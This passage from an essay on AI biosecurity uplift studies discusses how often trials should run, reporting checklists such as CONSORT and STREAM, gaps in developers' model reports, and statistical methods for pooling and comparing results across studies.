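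Righetti concludes in his post for METR that a trial for every release is infeasible. He proposes a separate series of in-depth trials, perhaps two a year at first, that would show how well the quicker tests predict real uplift. Developers would keep using the quick tests for each release. Epoch AI had also suggested in-depth studies at regular intervals, such as every six months. Righetti adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so including another model is straightforward once the participants are there, though each group is then smaller.

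Even with two trials a year, the evidence would lag behind current models. If a trial and its analysis each take two months, the results describe models that are four months old at publication and ten months old when the next results replace them. To rule out danger from current models, the upper end of the interval would therefore have to be well below the limit. For example, if the gain from AI doubled every six months, it would roughly triple in ten months, so a trial would have to rule out gains above about 3 points to support a limit of 10. Google already uses a similar idea in its "alert thresholds", which it designs to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

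The proposal also needs quick tests on which models still score differently. If every new model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark, researchers can't use a trial to work out which score signals danger. Righetti mentions a continuous trial as another option, in which researchers keep recruiting participants and observe them as new models come out. This would shorten the delay, but the later participants might be more practised with AI than the earlier ones, so each model would need a control group recruited at the same time.

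Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can tighten its safeguards after a trial finds a problem, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He also wants developers to build and test safeguards before any trial shows a need for them, since the filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took months to develop. Neither precaution is enough when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies. The trial would then have to come before the release.

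## What a report must state for its number to be comparable

Readers can redo a study's arithmetic or allow for an unusual control group only if the report includes the necessary details. AI researchers and developers have not agreed on which details are necessary. Medical researchers have had a list for their own studies since 1996, and most proposals for AI borrow from it.

### The checklist for medical trials

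CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for reporting randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram that tracks participants from recruitment to analysis. For every outcome, a report must give each group's result, the number of people analysed, and the effect size with its confidence interval. If the outcome is pass or fail, the report must give the effect in both absolute and relative terms. A report of the "4.16 times" result would therefore also have to give the absolute difference, which is about 12 percentage points.

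The checklist also covers who could take part, what each group actually received, how the team chose its sample size, and what the team changed after the trial began. It gives no guidance on how to run a trial, so a badly designed one can satisfy every item, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the list to grade quality.

CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends giving both an absolute and a relative effect, with confidence intervals, when the outcome is pass or fail. Many medical researchers don't follow it. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* (Rombach, Knight and colleagues, 2020) examined 200 trials published in January 2019 with this kind of main outcome. Only 8% gave both effects with intervals, and 38% gave a p-value with no effect size. A review of 16,604 trials found that 25 of 27 checklist items were reported more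 completely in journals that endorse CONSORT, although better journals may be more likely to endorse it. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no journal editor can return an incomplete one for correction.

### STREAM and the model reports of 2025

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent for AI. It sets 28 criteria for developers' reports on chemical and biological testing, covering the threat a test relates to, how the test works, how evaluators elicited the model's best performance, the model's scores, the human or other baseline, and the conclusions. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies all 28.

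STREAM applies to benchmarks, so a developer could get full marks without reporting anything useful about its uplift trials. An appendix gives provisional advice on reporting these trials, based on interviews with people who had run them. The advice is for researchers to state how they defined a novice, how they kept the control group from using AI, what AI training participants received, and which models, safeguards and extra tools the AI group had.

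Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For any one test, the Opus 4 report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 criteria and the Gemini report no more than 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. No report gave an example question or the combination of results that would have changed its conclusion.

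A missing detail can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test. It had used a version in which each question has only one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the 59% scores would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

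Reports on human performance have similar gaps. *HumanVQA* (2026), a paper on how people perform on visual tests, audited 101 benchmark reports. It found that 49 gave a human baseline and only one of those stated a time limit. These benchmarks don't measure misuse, but "better than humans" means little in any field if readers can't tell whether the humans had ten seconds or an hour.

### Proposals for trials with people

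The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed changes to the studies themselves as well as to reporting. They wanted standard control tools, fixed model versions, and libraries of shared tasks, which several organisations could build together to spread the cost. One suggested asking experts and decision-makers, before a study begins, how well its task represents the real activity and what they would conclude from a given result.

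The most detailed proposal comes from Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Among its 33 guidelines, several bear directly on comparison:

- name the study design, the participants, the AI tool and the alternative in the title or abstract
- choose a single main outcome before collecting data
- publish means, standard deviations and group sizes so that others can combine the results
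- give the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off
- disclose any support from a company whose product is under test

Kelly and colleagues also want researchers to share their data and code, and outsiders to check them. They cite a project in which independent analysts reanalysed the data behind published social and behavioural research. The analysts reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time but closely matched the original estimate only 34% of the time. Two teams can therefore publish different percentages from the same data. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves a study.

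The proposals disagree about which statistical errors matter more. Kelly and colleagues worry about false alarms in a young field and recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous model, so they keep the usual 0.05 threshold, raise statistical power from 80% to 95%, and want lenient corrections for multiple tests. Either rule requires about two-thirds more participants than the usual 0.05 threshold with 80% power. The laboratory trial's result for cell culture among regular attenders, with a p-value of 0.025, meets the 0.05 threshold but not the 0.005 one. Readers can apply either rule if a report gives the effect, its interval and the exact p-value.

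A report should state which effects its trial could have missed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing the sample size based on the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a success rate five times the control group's. If 5% of the control group succeed, a trial needs only about 76 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting that effect, but it would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting a doubling.

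They also ask for a third condition, the AI working alone. Dividing the score of people with AI by the higher of the people-alone and AI-alone scores shows whether the combination does better than either alone. On the molecular biology test that Zhang and colleagues used, the LLMs alone scored 0.49 and novices using them scored 0.25, so this ratio is only 0.51. Reporting the AI's own score takes little extra work and lets readers distinguish what the model can do from what people got out of it.

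### A minimum list

These proposals contain dozens of requirements. A reader who wants to compare two uplift figures needs at least the following:

- **Raw results:** how many people succeeded out of how many in each group, or each group's mean and standard deviation if graders awarded marks
- **Effect:** the percentage-point difference and a clearly labelled ratio, both with 95% intervals
- **Control:** the tools the control group could use, and the dates of the study
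- **AI:** exact model versions, extra tools, and which safeguards were on
- **Participants:** who qualified, how the team recruited them, and their training and experience with AI
- **Time:** the limit, and ideally the success rate at several earlier points
- **Scoring:** what counted as success, who graded, whether they knew which group a participant was in, and how often graders agreed
- **Exclusions:** everyone who dropped out or whom the team removed, by group, with reasons
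- **Advance plan:** the main outcome, sample size and any safety limit, with a note of later changes

The counts matter most when successes are rare. Vaccaro and colleagues treat a ratio with a control rate of zero as infinite and call it a "novel-capability flag" that deserves the highest scrutiny. But if none of ten people in a control group succeed, their true success rate could still be as high as 26%. One success among ten people with AI would raise the flag even if the AI had made no difference. Readers need the counts to distinguish a control result of 0 of 10 from 0 of 1,000, since both give an infinite ratio.

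A report must state the exact model version and the date of the control group's tools, because models and search engines change. Medicine has no close counterpart to either item because pills and placebos rarely change.

### Three biology studies against the list

The table applies most of the list to three biology studies that people often cite together. All three used AI models from 2025 and gave their control groups internet access, so they look easier to compare than a biology study and a cyber study.

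| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results without and with AI | About 5% and 17%, adjusted | 5 of 76 and 4 of 77 | 25% and 63% of the marks |
| Published ratio | 4.16, an odds ratio | 0.79, a success ratio | 2.53, a ratio of mean scores |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 | None for the ratio |
| Control tools | Web search without AI summaries | Internet with LLMs, email and messaging blocked | "Basic internet resources" |
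| Models | Several, one added midway | Several, two added late | One |
| Safeguards | On | Safety classifiers off | Removed |
| Participants | 57 biology novices | 153 people with little or no laboratory experience | 8 to 10 per group |
| Time | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Up to 39 four-hour sessions | Up to two days |
| Success | Correct answers and working code | Completing three laboratory tasks | Marks for a written plan |

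Readers can fix the problem in the second row themselves by converting the results to the same measure. As ratios of success rates or scores, the results are about 3.4, 0.79 and 2.5. In percentage points, they are about 12, −1 and 38. Zhang and colleagues' result is the largest as a ratio, while Anthropic's is the largest in percentage points.

Other gaps, such as the undefined "±" beside Anthropic's scores, are harder for outsiders to fill. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of published studies lists this trial's sample size as "not provided". McCaslin and colleagues and Paskov and colleagues both cite the trial's system card as an example of too little detail on methods. The 5% and 17% from Zhang and colleagues come from a statistical model, so a reader can't recover the odds ratio by counting right answers.

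The laboratory trial is a good example of how to report exclusions and planning. Hong and colleagues reported results with and without the dropouts, chose their main outcome beforehand and said which analysis they added afterwards. Anthropic also set limits in advance, but one of them was a fivefold gain, which its test could not show. Planning in advance prevents a team from changing a limit later, but the limit can still be badly chosen.

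Even if Anthropic published each participant's score and every other gap were filled, the three figures would not be comparable, because the studies set different tasks, such as writing a plan and carrying out an experiment. Complete reports would still help by showing readers why they should not rank the results. By contrast, Anthropic's 42% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for Claude Opus 4 are comparable, because both groups did the same task in the same trial and were scored with the same rubric.

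### Pooling the results

Researchers often deal with scattered results by averaging them in a meta-analysis. The usual method gives more weight to more precise studies:

pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × xᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

where xᵢ is a study's effect (for ratios, its logarithm) and SEᵢ is its standard error. To see how much the studies disagree, statisticians calculate

Q = Σwᵢ(xᵢ − pooled effect)² and I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

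where k is the number of studies. I² estimates the share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance.

Nothing in the arithmetic prevents someone from pooling the computer study with the laboratory trial. The results would be as follows:

| | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 4.16 | 2.6 to 6.9 |
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 0.78 | 0.2 to 3.0 |
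| Pooled, assuming one true effect | 3.45 | 2.2 to 5.4 |
| Pooled, allowing the true effect to vary | 2.0 | 0.4 to 10 |

The I² is 81%, although that figure is very uncertain with only two studies. The first pooled result looks precise and significant, but it depends on assuming that AI helps equally with both kinds of task. The second drops that assumption and is compatible with AI cutting the odds of success by more than half or multiplying them by ten. Neither result describes the uplift a real attacker would get, because an average of quiz questions and cell culture doesn't correspond to any real project. If researchers published ten more studies of quiz questions, the pooled figure would rise without any change in what AI can do.

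Pooling works well when studies estimate the same quantity. If four laboratories ran the trial by Hong and colleagues at the same time and each got the same result, the interval around the success ratio would shrink from 0.24–2.62 to about 0.43–1.44, which is narrow enough to rule out a doubling. At the original trial's price, the four trials would cost about $7.6 million in total.

Selective publication can bias even a careful average. Vaccaro and colleagues listed nine evaluations of harmful tasks. Five reported enough to calculate a ratio, with values between 0.94 and 2.5. The other four gave no figures, and none had found a significant effect. An average of the available ratios therefore leaves out some of the least alarming evidence. Persuasion research has more studies to pool, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found that their results depend heavily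 on context. An average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of one chatbot on one audience.

### Comparing models through a shared control

A network meta-analysis compares treatments that no trial has tested side by side. If one trial compares model A with web search and another compares model B with web search, statisticians can estimate how A compares with B by subtracting one effect from the other, or by dividing if the effects are ratios.

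An indirect comparison of two models works only if "web search" means the same thing in both trials. Suppose novices succeed 17% of the time with either model. In model A's trial, the control group uses a search engine without AI summaries and succeeds 5% of the time. In model B's trial, the search engine includes AI summaries and the control group succeeds 8% of the time. The gains are 12 and 9 points, so model A appears 3 points better even though the models are equally helpful.

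Two ways of comparing models give very different results for Anthropic's trials of virus reconstruction protocols. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as their control group, and people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as theirs. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives Opus 4.5 an advantage of 8%, while dividing the AI groups' scores directly (0.67 by 0.50) gives 34%. The 34% includes any benefit from the two extra days that Opus 4.5 users had. Comparing the ratios corrects for the extra time only if it multiplies everyone's score by the same factor, with or without AI.

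Indirect comparisons are also imprecise because they include the errors of both trials. Two separate trials, each with its own control group, need about four times as many participants in total to estimate the difference between A and B as precisely as a direct trial. A direct trial can also check an indirect estimate. If the two disagree by more than chance would explain, the controls or the participants probably differed in some important way.

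### Anchor tasks and repeated reference groups

Uplift researchers could also plan for comparison from the start by including the same short anchor task in every study, alongside the task they mainly want to study. School examiners similarly put some of the same questions in different exams to compare their difficulty.

Suppose study X's control group passes the anchor task 20% of the time and its main task 10% of the time. Study Y's control group passes the same anchor 40% of the time and a different main task 25% of the time. Study Y's participants had odds of 0.67 of passing the anchor, compared with 0.25 in study X, or 2.7 times as high. Dividing their odds on the main task (0.33) by 2.7 gives about 0.125, so study X's participants would be expected to pass Y's main task about 11% of the time. They passed their own main task 10% of the time, so the two main tasks are about equally hard,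 and study Y's pass rate was higher because it recruited more capable people.

The calculation assumes that whatever made Y's participants better at the anchor helped them equally on the main task. That is plausible if the tasks are alike, such as two laboratory procedures, but it is a poor assumption if the anchor is a quiz and the main task takes eight weeks of laboratory work. Most teams would only have the resources for a short anchor like the quiz.

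To account for changes over time, each new study would include a reference group of participants who use the same old model. Suppose the reference group succeeds 20% of the time in one year's trial and 28% in the next, while people using each year's newest model go from 40% to 48%. Without the reference group, the newest model would appear to have improved by 8 points. The equal rise in the reference group suggests that people got better at using AI or that something about the study got easier.

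A reference group needs the same model for years. A model that anyone can download would suit this, because the developer cannot alter or withdraw existing copies. A company's guarantee to keep its model unchanged for one study would be too short. The extra group costs money, so a study with a fixed budget would have fewer people to test the new model.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest avoiding some human trials by fitting a regression that predicts a model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would run a trial only to check the prediction or when the prediction crosses a limit. The idea is sensible, but the regression needs comparable uplift figures. Their review supplies nine ratios, for tasks as different as answering research questions and planning an attack. A regression fitted to those ratios would mix differences between models with differences between studies.

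### Secrecy, cost and frozen tasks

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, because describing which steps a model helped with could guide an attacker, and a striking result could attract attackers to the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out this material, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. When Reed and colleagues scored model reports, they were prepared to accept such a statement in place of the missing details.

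Most of the minimum list can be published safely. An attacker would learn very little from group sizes, success rates, uncertainty intervals and time limits, especially once a developer has announced that its model multiplied people's scores by 2.5. The task and the rubric are more sensitive, but a team can describe them in general terms. Companies may also regard their methods for getting the best out of a model as trade secrets, but readers can interpret a trial without seeing every prompt.

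For details too sensitive to publish, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that institutes in the US and UK keep sealed records of study plans. Researchers would submit a plan before collecting data, and independent reviewers would check the methods. The institute could later confirm that the researchers hadn't changed the main outcome after seeing the results. For finished studies, Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested advisory boards of specialists and several levels of access, so that a regulator could read more than the public.

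Sealed disclosure by itself helps only the people allowed to see the sealed material. If an institute says it has inspected a trial, other readers still cannot tell how that trial's 2.5 relates to another company's 1.5. But an institute that held participants' work from several developers could have one panel grade all the plans under one rubric, without knowing which model had helped, and publish the scores. That would remove a difference between studies, at least where the participants had been set similar tasks. The main obstacle is that companies would have to hand over the material, and an institute that depends on them for early access to models is in a weak position to insist. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that contracts can protect a researcher's right to publish, but whether a company accepts such terms depends on which side needs the other more.

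Cost is a weaker objection to reporting than to the larger reforms. A team already knows its group sizes and time limits and can write them down in an afternoon. Larger samples, extra groups and outside verification are expensive, and Kelly and colleagues concede that small teams may struggle with their guidelines. One interviewee suggested getting comparison groups cheaply from staged product releases, in which some customers get access before others. This would suit research on office work better than research on misuse, since a company can't ask its customers to plan attacks.

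The objection I find hardest to answer is that a standard can keep a bad task in use. If every team uses the same task, their results can be compared but may all be irrelevant. AI models may also learn the task from published solutions, and scores may reach the ceiling. Shared task libraries and anchor tasks have these problems, but checklists such as CONSORT and STREAM mostly avoid them because they specify what researchers disclose and let them choose the tasks.

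Vaccaro and colleagues hope to identify bad tasks by rating every task on characteristics such as complexity, required knowledge and duration, and then testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. But researchers can't measure uplift on truly dangerous tasks, so they have to extrapolate from safer ones. The proposed pass mark is also unclear. In the main text, they suggest that a task should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%.

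Even without a perfect measure, a library can replace its tasks in stages. Before retiring a task, researchers would give it and its replacement to the same participants in at least one study. They could then relate later results on the new task to earlier results on the old one, much as statisticians link a price index when they change the basket of goods. Each link adds error. If all the links are equally precise, a comparison across four links has twice the standard error of a comparison across one, so a library that replaced its tasks with every new model would soon stop producing comparable results.
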